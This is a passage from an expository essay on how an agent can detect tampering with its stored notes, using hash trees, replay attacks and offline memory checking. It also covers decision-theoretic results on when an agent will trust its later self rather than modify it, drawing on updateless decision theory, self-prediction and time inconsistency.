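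Methods designed for random errors don't protect against tampering. If the agent writes every line three times and takes a majority vote, it can recover from one smudge, but a tamperer will change all three copies. Naor and Rothblum make this point about error-correcting codes in general in *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*. These codes assume a limit on how much has changed, but a tamperer who can rewrite everything may leave a perfect encoding of a different file.

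The usual solution uses a *hash function*, which turns a string of any length into a short one of fixed length, called its *hash*. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two strings with the same hash. The agent could keep a hash of the whole notebook in its safe memory, but it would then have to read the whole notebook to check one line. A *hash tree* avoids this by hashing each line and then combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the *root*, is left.

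We can work through a tree with four items by using a toy hash function that keeps only the last two digits of a sum. To hash an item, multiply it by 7 and add 1. To combine two hashes, add 3 times the left one, 7 times the right one, and 2. Let the items be 12, 45, 30 and 71:

| Hash | Made from | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | first item | 7 × 12 + 1 = 85 | 85 |
| b | second item | 7 × 45 + 1 = 316 | 16 |
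| c | third item | 7 × 30 + 1 = 211 | 11 |
| d | fourth item | 7 × 71 + 1 = 498 | 98 |
| g | a and b | 3 × 85 + 7 × 16 + 2 = 369 | 69 |
| h | c and d | 3 × 11 + 7 × 98 + 2 = 721 | 21 |
| k (root) | g and h | 3 × 69 + 7 × 21 + 2 = 356 | 56 |

The agent keeps 56 in its safe memory and everything else in the notebook. To check the third item, it reads the item, 30, together with d = 98 and g = 69. From these it calculates c = 11, h = 21 and k = 56, which matches the number in its safe memory. If someone has changed the item to 31, the agent gets c = 18, h = 42 and k = 3, and knows that something is wrong.

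The toy function is too weak for real use. A tamperer who changes the third item to 31 can also change d from 98 to 95. Then 3 × 18 + 7 × 95 + 2 = 721, so h is 21 again and the root is 56. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

The tree also needs different formulas for items and for pairs of hashes, because otherwise someone could pass off a pair as an item. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* puts a 0 in front of each item and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing them.

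To check one line in a four-line notebook, the agent needs two other hashes. In a notebook of a million lines it needs 20, and doubling the number of lines adds one more.

### Old pages put back

A tamperer can restore an old page without forging anything. Suppose the third item, 30, stands for "the sorting program is correct". The agent later finds a bug and replaces the item with 35, "the sorting program fails on empty lists". The new hashes are c = 46, h = 26 and k = 91, so the agent replaces the old root, 56, with 91 in its safe memory. The tamperer then puts back the old page, with the old item and all the old hashes. The agent wrote every number on that page, and the numbers are consistent, but they give a root of 56 and the agent now expects 91.

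This trick is called a *replay attack*, and it defeats simpler methods. If the agent used a secret key to calculate a short tag for each line, nobody without the key could make a valid tag for a new line, but an old line would still have its valid tag. Adding the date wouldn't help, because the old line would have the correct old date and the agent wouldn't know that a newer line had ever existed.

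Blum and others combined tags with a tree of counts. Each line has a count of how many times the agent has written it, and each point higher in the tree has the sum of the counts below it. If the agent has written the third of four lines twice and the others once, the counts are 1, 1, 2 and 1, the sums are 2 and 3, and the total is 5. The total stays in safe memory. If a tamperer restores the old third line, its count is 1, so the two counts on that side add up to 2 instead of 3. The tamperer could also restore the old sum of 2, but the total would then be 4 instead of 5, and making the counts match the stored total would require a tag that the agent never made.

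### What checking costs

Dwork and colleagues attribute the extra reading in these schemes to replay attacks, and show how to shift work between reading and writing. Their trees can have more than two branches at each point. With 100 branches at each point, a tree for a million lines has only three levels. Either reading or writing then touches only a few places in the store, while the other touches about 300. Reading should be the lighter operation if an agent consults its notebook constantly but rarely changes it, and writing should be if the agent records measurements all day and seldom looks at them.

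They also proved a lower bound for checkers that decide where to look without using chance or anything they have already read, as every known design then did. For a store of n items, such a checker must look in at least log n / log log n places for one read and one write together, up to a constant factor. *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* (Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, 2025) proved the first tight lower bound for memory checkers in general, which ruled out cleverer designs that could beat this limit. An agent with a small safe memory therefore can't keep the number of places it must look fixed for both reading and writing as its notebook grows. The trees with many branches can keep that number fixed for reading, but for writing it then grows as a power of the notebook's size.

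These results assume a tamperer with limited computing power. Naor and Rothblum show that, against a tamperer with unlimited power, the size of the safe memory multiplied by the number of bits read per check must be at least proportional to the size of the file. For a file of a million bits, an agent that reads 1,000 bits per check needs a safe memory of at least 1,000 bits, apart from a constant factor. They also show that a substantially better scheme can exist only if *one-way functions* exist, which are functions that are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

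Checking takes much less work if the agent can wait for the result. In *offline* checking, the agent stores each line with the time at which it last read or wrote it, and keeps two running hashes in safe memory, one of everything written and one of everything read. Suppose it writes φ on line 3 at time 1. The first hash now covers "φ, line 3, time 1". When it reads the line at time 2, it adds the same entry to the second hash, writes the line back with the new time, and adds "φ, line 3, time 2" to the first. At the end it reads every line it has used once more, and the two hashes should match. If someone changed φ to not-φ in the meantime, the second hash will include an entry that the agent never wrote. The agent must also reject any line with a time in the future. Each operation takes a fixed amount of work on average, and the method works even against a tamperer with unlimited computing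 power.

In an example from Fischlin (1997), a bank keeps the record of a customer's withdrawals, and the customer's smart card holds only a small hash. At the end of the month, the customer prints the record and the card checks it. This would suit an agent that consults its notebook many times while planning and does nothing irreversible until the check is complete. It would not help an agent that has to act on each line as it reads it.

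None of these methods repairs the notebook. A tamperer can still destroy a line, leaving the agent knowing only that the line is unreliable. The agent can then redo the proof or look for a backup, which is better than installing a faulty program, but a tamperer who only wants to slow it down may still succeed.

### An intact record of a mistake

If the root matches, the agent knows that it wrote the line, but not whether the line is true. At a prior of 0.01, a hash tree raises the credence that the line supports from 0.11 to 0.33, the most that even a perfect record of the writer's verdict allows.

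Certificate Transparency helps people detect bad certificates but doesn't prevent them. Browsers rely on certificates from authorities that vouch for websites' identities, and authorities sometimes issue certificates to the wrong people. The system described by Laurie and colleagues keeps public logs of certificates in hash trees, and a website's owner can search these logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. This protection depends on someone who knows which certificates are legitimate checking the logs.

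A tamperer can also act before the agent writes anything down. Someone who gives the agent a false test result or a subtly flawed lemma doesn't need to alter the notebook, because the agent will record the wrong conclusion itself and the tree will preserve it.

When several agents share a store, whoever controls the log can also show them different versions of it, each with a matching root. Two copies of an agent could both check every entry and still rely on contradictory records, unless they compare roots. If one root is older than the other, they can ask for a *consistency proof*, a short list of hashes showing that the newer tree contains everything in the older one, in the same order. If a log had root k at four items and has since grown to seven, the proof is a single hash of the three new items, which should produce the new root when combined with k.

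### The part that nothing checks

The root can't be stored in the notebook, because the tamperer who put back the old page could then also change the root from 91 back to 56. The safe memory must be up to date as well as unaltered. An agent that restores its safe memory from Monday's backup will accept Monday's notebook, including the sorting program that it rejected on Tuesday.

If the scheme uses tags, the agent must also keep a key secret. Anyone can guess an s-bit secret with probability 2⁻ˢ, which is about 1 in 1,000 for 10 bits and negligible for 128. Naor and Rothblum point out that one of the original schemes needs a safe memory that is reliable but not secret. That scheme is useful to an agent whose memory other people can read, though the agent must still be sure that they can't write to the safe memory.

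Even a good hash function doesn't give certainty. There are more possible lines than hashes, so some false lines would match the root, and the agent is relying on nobody finding them. The statement "any line that matches the root is one I wrote" is therefore false if it covers every line that could be put in the notebook. An agent that acts only on proofs can't use it, but one that works with credences can assign a probability very close to 1 to having written the matching line it is reading, if it believes the hash function is as hard to break as it seems.

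Finally, the agent has to trust the procedure that does the checking. If someone has altered it to report a match every time, the tree can't reveal tampering. The agent could check the procedure with a second one, but then it would have to trust the second. Engineers call a component at the end of such a chain a *root of trust*. Safari Books Online's *Trust* quotes a glossary from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, which defines it as a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". The Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?* explains that it is often a separate chip that keeps keys away from ordinary software. This makes tampering harder, but the agent still has to trust whoever made the chip.

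No design for the agent's own code can remove this dependence. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a companion paper by Orseau and Ring, lets the environment change the agent's code as well as its memory. For every reward-seeking agent, there is then an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment may be very unlikely, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the world, not about the agent's own reasoning.

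The agent can limit what it has to assume is intact to one hash, perhaps a key, and a checking program that might be a few dozen lines long. It could prove a good deal about such a short program before relying on it, but it would still have to trust that the program it later runs is the same one.

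## When will an agent leave its later self unaltered?

An agent that leaves a decision to its later self must trust that self's choices as well as its beliefs. Demski and colleagues define this trust between single moments of an agent, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Whether it trusts the other therefore depends on which modifications are available, since an agent might want to improve its later self's eyesight but leave its goals unchanged. The two moments can also belong to different agents, such as a person and a machine whose choices the person could overrule.

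An agent that acts only on proofs needs a soundness schema before it can approve a successor. Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximise expected utility. They give proof sketches for three theorems about when such agents have no incentive to rewrite themselves.

### Wanting to bind a later self

An agent may want to alter its later self even if neither self makes a mistake. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on the result will refuse. Its earlier self can foresee this and would alter it to pay.

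*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. An updateless agent judges its actions by its prior, the credences it had before observing anything, so it pays Omega, as it would have wanted to commit to doing. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* gives the usual argument that such agents never need to bind or rewrite themselves, because they already honour every commitment they would have wanted to make. It also raises the question of what the agent should do if Omega repeatedly asks for another $10 on the same toss.

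We can picture an agent's policy as a table with one row for each possible observation and an action in each row. Demski and colleagues use two versions of the theory. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table at once, picking the one with the highest expected utility. UDT 1.0 fills in one row at a time. When it observes o, it picks the action a that maximises

> E(utility | "I do a when I observe o"),

and it may be uncertain what it does in the other rows.

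They show the difference with a game. You ask the agent to press a red or green button, erase its memory of the press, then ask again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout. UDT 1.1 compares whole tables and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 may press red, because if it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press will be red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. Red looks better whenever that chance is above two in three.

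At the first press, the UDT 1.0 agent would want to rewire its later self to press green, so that it could press green now and be sure of $10. If you didn't tell it which press it was making, both presses would fall in the same row, and it would choose green without any rewiring.

### Two theorems that come too easily

The first theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. It assumes *Policy Fairness*, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. For any policy that rewires a later self, there is another that produces the same behaviour without rewiring, because it has the desired actions in its table from the start. The two policies are therefore equally good.

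Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation has already filled in every row, so the agent at one moment isn't really trusting itself at another. The agent with the notebook would have to decide on Monday how to respond to everything it might read on Tuesday, and it wanted to leave that work to its later self.

UDT 1.0 leaves work for later, but the button game shows that it can fail to trust itself. The second theorem excludes such games by assuming *Policy Coordination*: if some table is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then the agent also judges each action in that table to be at least as good as its actual action in the same row. Suppose the agent strictly preferred to modify itself at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that the table in which the agent only pretends to modify itself is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the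 agent must then judge pretending to be at least as good as modifying, which contradicts its strict preference.

The agent in the button game violates Policy Coordination, since it prefers pressing green twice to pressing red twice but rates a single green press below a single red one. The paper objects that the theorem's result depends almost entirely on this assumption. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it already rates its own decisions highly, not because of anything it knows about how it makes them.

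### Trusting a choice before it is made

The third theorem replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five assumptions, which let the agent reason about its own decision procedure. Suppose that on Monday the agent has a parcel sent to its home or its office. On Tuesday, having forgotten which, it decides where to wait. The expected utilities are:

| | Waits at home | Waits at the office |
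|---|---|---|
| Parcel goes home | 8 | 0 |
| Parcel goes to the office | 0 | 6 |

On Monday the agent could also rewire Tuesday's self to wait in a particular place. The five assumptions are:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each modification fixes the action in exactly one other row, and the action it fixes is not itself a modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: rewiring Tuesday's self is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire it, given that Tuesday's self would do the same thing anyway.
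- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: suppose Tuesday's self will do its part of the best pair of actions, whatever that is. Given this, the best Monday action is worth at least as much as the best pair.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the Tuesday action that looks best on its own is also Tuesday's part of the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will take whichever action its rule rates highest, though it may not know which action that is.

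We now consider any modification, such as sending the parcel to the office and rewiring Tuesday's self to wait there. We assume that pretending to rewire has no downside.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth as much as sending the parcel to the office and having Tuesday's self wait there anyway, which is 6.
2. This is at most the value of the best ordinary Monday action combined with the same Tuesday action, which is also 6.
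3. That is at most the value of the best pair, which is 8.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, some ordinary Monday action is worth at least 8, given that Tuesday's self does its part of the best pair, whatever that is.
5. By Action Coordination, we can replace this condition with "Tuesday's self does whatever looks best on its own" without changing the value.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain of this new condition, so we can drop it.

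Some ordinary Monday action is therefore worth at least 8, and the modification is no better. Sending the parcel home and modifying Tuesday's self to wait there would be worth exactly 8, so the agent has no reason to prefer that either. The agent can work this out without predicting where Tuesday's self would wait.

Action Coordination still excludes cases like the button game. If the agent thinks the chance that the parcel went home is below about 43%, waiting at the office looks better when considered on its own, although waiting at home is part of the best pair of actions.

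### How good will the choice be?

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The assumption requires the agent to value the description "whatever comes out best" at least as highly as it would value the best pair if it considered that pair directly. This is a stronger claim than the uncontroversial one that the highest-valued action has the highest value.

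An agent that hasn't finished its calculations may still choose to alter its later self. Suppose it would correctly value any pair it considered, but it hasn't compared all the pairs and thinks there is only a 75% chance that "home" is the answer. Sending the parcel home is then worth 0.75 × 8 = 6, while also rewiring Tuesday's self to wait there is worth 8. The agent would give up almost 2 units of utility to rewire its later self, even though that self was going to choose correctly.

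The assumption can also fail when a predictor reacts to the agent's choice. Suppose two buttons each pay 1 unit, but the predictor disconnects whichever one it expects the agent to press. An agent that can't guess its own choice may value each button at 0.5 but value "whichever I press" at 0.

The words "at least" allow overestimates, so an agent that greatly overrates its later self can satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax and leave a terrible decision-maker in place. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent does not want to interfere, but an overconfident agent may meet them when it should interfere.

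Some of the other assumptions demand a lot of self-knowledge, because they place one expectation inside another and the agent has to reason about its own credences. Demski and colleagues suggest doing this within the 2013 construction of Christiano and others, although no computer could run the result. They expect that Limited Self-Modification can be relaxed only partly, because an agent that learns from experience can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time.

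### Allowing a small error

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated manuscript, weakens the assumption by allowing an error of ε. Its first result is that no modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. This follows because only line 4 of the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax, and that line now falls short by at most ε. In the parcel example, ε is 2.

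The manuscript also claims that the average error tends to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds. This requires further assumptions, including that the agent's action in one row gives no evidence about its action in the other. For example, suppose action A gives a reward of 0.9 if the other row contains the good action and 0.2 if it contains the bad one, while action B gives 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 whichever action the other row contains. But if choosing A is a sign that the other row contains the bad action, and choosing B is a sign that it contains the good one, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8.

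The manuscript offers two ways to do without this independence. The first guarantees tiling only when the agent's actual choice is the best response to anything in the other row, a restriction that may exclude the best policy overall. The second requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions forever, though less and less often, which is reasonable for parcels but not if one of the combinations is fatal.

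Even if the proofs are correct, an average error that tends to zero is a weak guarantee against permanent changes. Suppose the error is 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all others. The average over 10,000 rounds is only 0.01, but the agent might prefer to rewrite itself in 100 of those rounds, and a single rewrite could change it permanently.

### What about a false memory?

Demski and colleagues treat memory as part of the observation. A self that reads "φ holds" in its notebook is therefore in a different row from one that reads "φ fails". The framework doesn't mark memories as true or false, so the agent can allow for false ones only through its prior.

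For example, suppose that φ had a prior credence of 0.5 and that there is a 5% chance that somebody has overwritten the line to read "φ holds". With the earlier error rates and stakes for the sorting program, the rule "install if the notebook says φ holds" has a prior expected value of 0.5 × 0.972 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.078 × 40 = 3.3 units. If the chance of overwriting is 50%, the expected value is −5.4, and an updateless agent will put "don't install" in the row for "φ holds". But the theorems also apply to an agent whose prior gives tampering zero probability, and such an agent may leave its later self unaltered and let that self act on forged notes.

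Under this framework, writing in the notebook isn't self-modification either. A false line puts the later self in a different row but doesn't change the table. So an agent that never wants to rewrite its later self might still want to control that self by choosing what it reads. The agent in the button game has a motive to do this because hiding the message "this is your second press" would put both presses in the same row.

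### Agents that are unsure of their own calculations

The three theorems leave open how an agent should treat the results of calculations it hasn't finished. Demski and colleagues outline an answer, which they present as preliminary and partly conjectural. It starts from a logical inductor, an algorithm that updates its credences in sentences day by day so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit it without limit.

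The early credences of a logical inductor can be almost anything, so they make a terrible prior for an updateless agent. Such an agent would keep deferring to the commitments it would have wanted to make before it had sensible credences. The proposed goal is for the agent to use what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. A variant of Omega's game illustrates this. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent watches Omega toss it several times before the toss that counts. If Omega's decision to pay depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over every series of tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and treat the coin as fair. Ideally, an agent would treat the results of its own thinking in the same way,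 but nobody has shown how to achieve this.

It is also unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking. The paper treats the agent's complete list of current credences as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to each possible list. But a sentence stating the whole list is much longer than any sentence on the list, so the logical inductor has no credence in it yet.

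*Bayesian logical induction*, an unpublished idea of Sam Eisenstat's, deals with this by adding credences for these long sentences. Let Q be a possible list for tomorrow, and Q[φ] the credence that it gives φ. Today's credences P must satisfy

> P(φ | "tomorrow's list is Q") = Q[φ].

This is van Fraassen's Reflection applied to a whole list of credences. When tomorrow comes, the agent just conditions on the list it turns out to have. (To keep the number of possible lists finite, Eisenstat rounds the credences.)

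An agent can meet these conditions by being certain that its credences will never change. If they then do change, it has to condition on something it gave a probability of zero. Demski and colleagues therefore want further conditions, including that expectations add up properly and that an agent that believes a general statement also believes its instances, even very long ones. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent that is unsure of its own calculations, and would give a more realistic tiling theorem. Demski's earlier work with Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for such agents, but no tiling theorem.

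### Predicting oneself

An agent can also plan by predicting what its later self will do, as it would predict the weather. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have credences about which *universe* they are in, where a universe determines both the agent's actions and its perceptions. In the simplest design, the agent chooses the action with the highest total of immediate and predicted future reward, assuming it will later act as its model of itself predicts.

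If the agent's prior gives positive probability to the actual universe, including the agent itself (the *grain-of-truth* condition), its predictions of its perceptions and actions converge to the truth. This also improves its planning. Suppose the agent plans two steps ahead and relies on its self-model after that. Once the self-model has learned to predict two-step planning, the agent is in effect planning four steps ahead, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, such an agent becomes an optimal planner with no limit on how far ahead it looks.

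The agent's own actions are evidence about its universe, so it can also learn from them about others like it. Meulemans and colleagues use the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, where cooperating is a sign that the copy will cooperate too. The same reasoning can apply in the button game. If the agent thinks its two presses have a 90% chance of matching, green is worth $9 and red $4.50, so it presses green and doesn't need to rewire anything. It couldn't reason this way under the assumption that one row provides no evidence about another.

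Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives a reason for an agent to predict its own actions rather than plan every step in advance. Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. If the robot assumes that it will always carry out its plans, it will keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It can learn to stay out of them if it predicts its own actions instead.

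But an agent that predicts its own actions can also be held back by doubts about itself. In an example that Wyeth credits to a colleague, an agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. The agent will jump in only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to choose to swim. Otherwise it stays on the shore and never finds out whether it would have swum. The convergence result doesn't help, because it covers only the history that actually happens.

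Wyeth tried to prove that an agent of this kind plans almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing the best next action. He used a reflective oracle so that the agent could consider universes containing agents as powerful as itself. He later added a note saying that the proof fails because the agent may undervalue actions it never takes, and that he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

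Suppose the swimmer gives a probability of 0.999 to the universe it is really in, where it stays on the shore but would swim if it jumped. The other 0.001 goes almost entirely to a universe where it jumps and sinks. Conditional on jumping, the first universe is impossible, so jumping looks almost worthless. The agent therefore stays on the shore, as it expected, and gets half of what it could have had, and this would still happen if the 0.999 were raised to 0.999999.

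### When distrust is correct

The swimmer was wrong about what it would do in the water, but an agent can also be right to distrust its later selves. Suppose each daily self chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2 and earns that many units. All the selves want to maximize the same total, in which each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. Each self chooses 1 if every earlier self did, and 0 otherwise. If a self considers choosing 2, it correctly predicts that all its successors would then choose 0. Its total would be 2 units, compared with 10 if it and its successors chose 1. So every self chooses 1, although the total would be 20 if they all chose 2.

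The trap depends on the threat that the next self will choose 0 after somebody has chosen 2, even though it would gain nothing by doing so. A standard result in dynamic programming rules out such traps when all the selves share the same discounted total and no self could improve that total by changing only its own action in any situation, including those that never arise. The swimmer's doubts were also about a situation of that kind.

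If an agent's preferences shift over time, it may be right to distrust its later self even when every self chooses sensibly. Suppose each self counts all later gains and losses at half their value. On Tuesday the agent can prepare for a task, at a loss of 1. If it has prepared, it can do the task on Wednesday, at a loss of 6, and gain 10 on Thursday. Tuesday's self would value the whole plan at −1 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 1. But on Wednesday, doing the task is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so Wednesday's self won't do it. Tuesday's self can foresee this and doesn't prepare. It would give up as much as 1 unit of value to force Wednesday's self to do the task. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that discounting by a fixed factor per unit of time avoids such reversals.

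When a task repeats, an agent may be able to trust its later self again without forcing it to act. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower as a bargain between a person's successive selves, in which giving in once makes it harder to believe that one will resist next time. Suppose the same task comes up every week, and the selves prepare only as long as no Wednesday self has ever skipped it. Each future week is worth 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 units, which Wednesday's self counts as 1.5, so even one future week outweighs the 1 unit it loses by working today. The bargain fails if the selves know which week is the last, because the last Wednesday self would have no future weeks to lose and would skip the task. The Wednesday self before it would expect this and skip too, and so on back to the first week.

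The selves also need to know whether the streak is intact, and an agent that doesn't remember earlier weeks has to check its notebook. One forged entry, such as "skipped the task in March", would end the arrangement even if every self had done its part.
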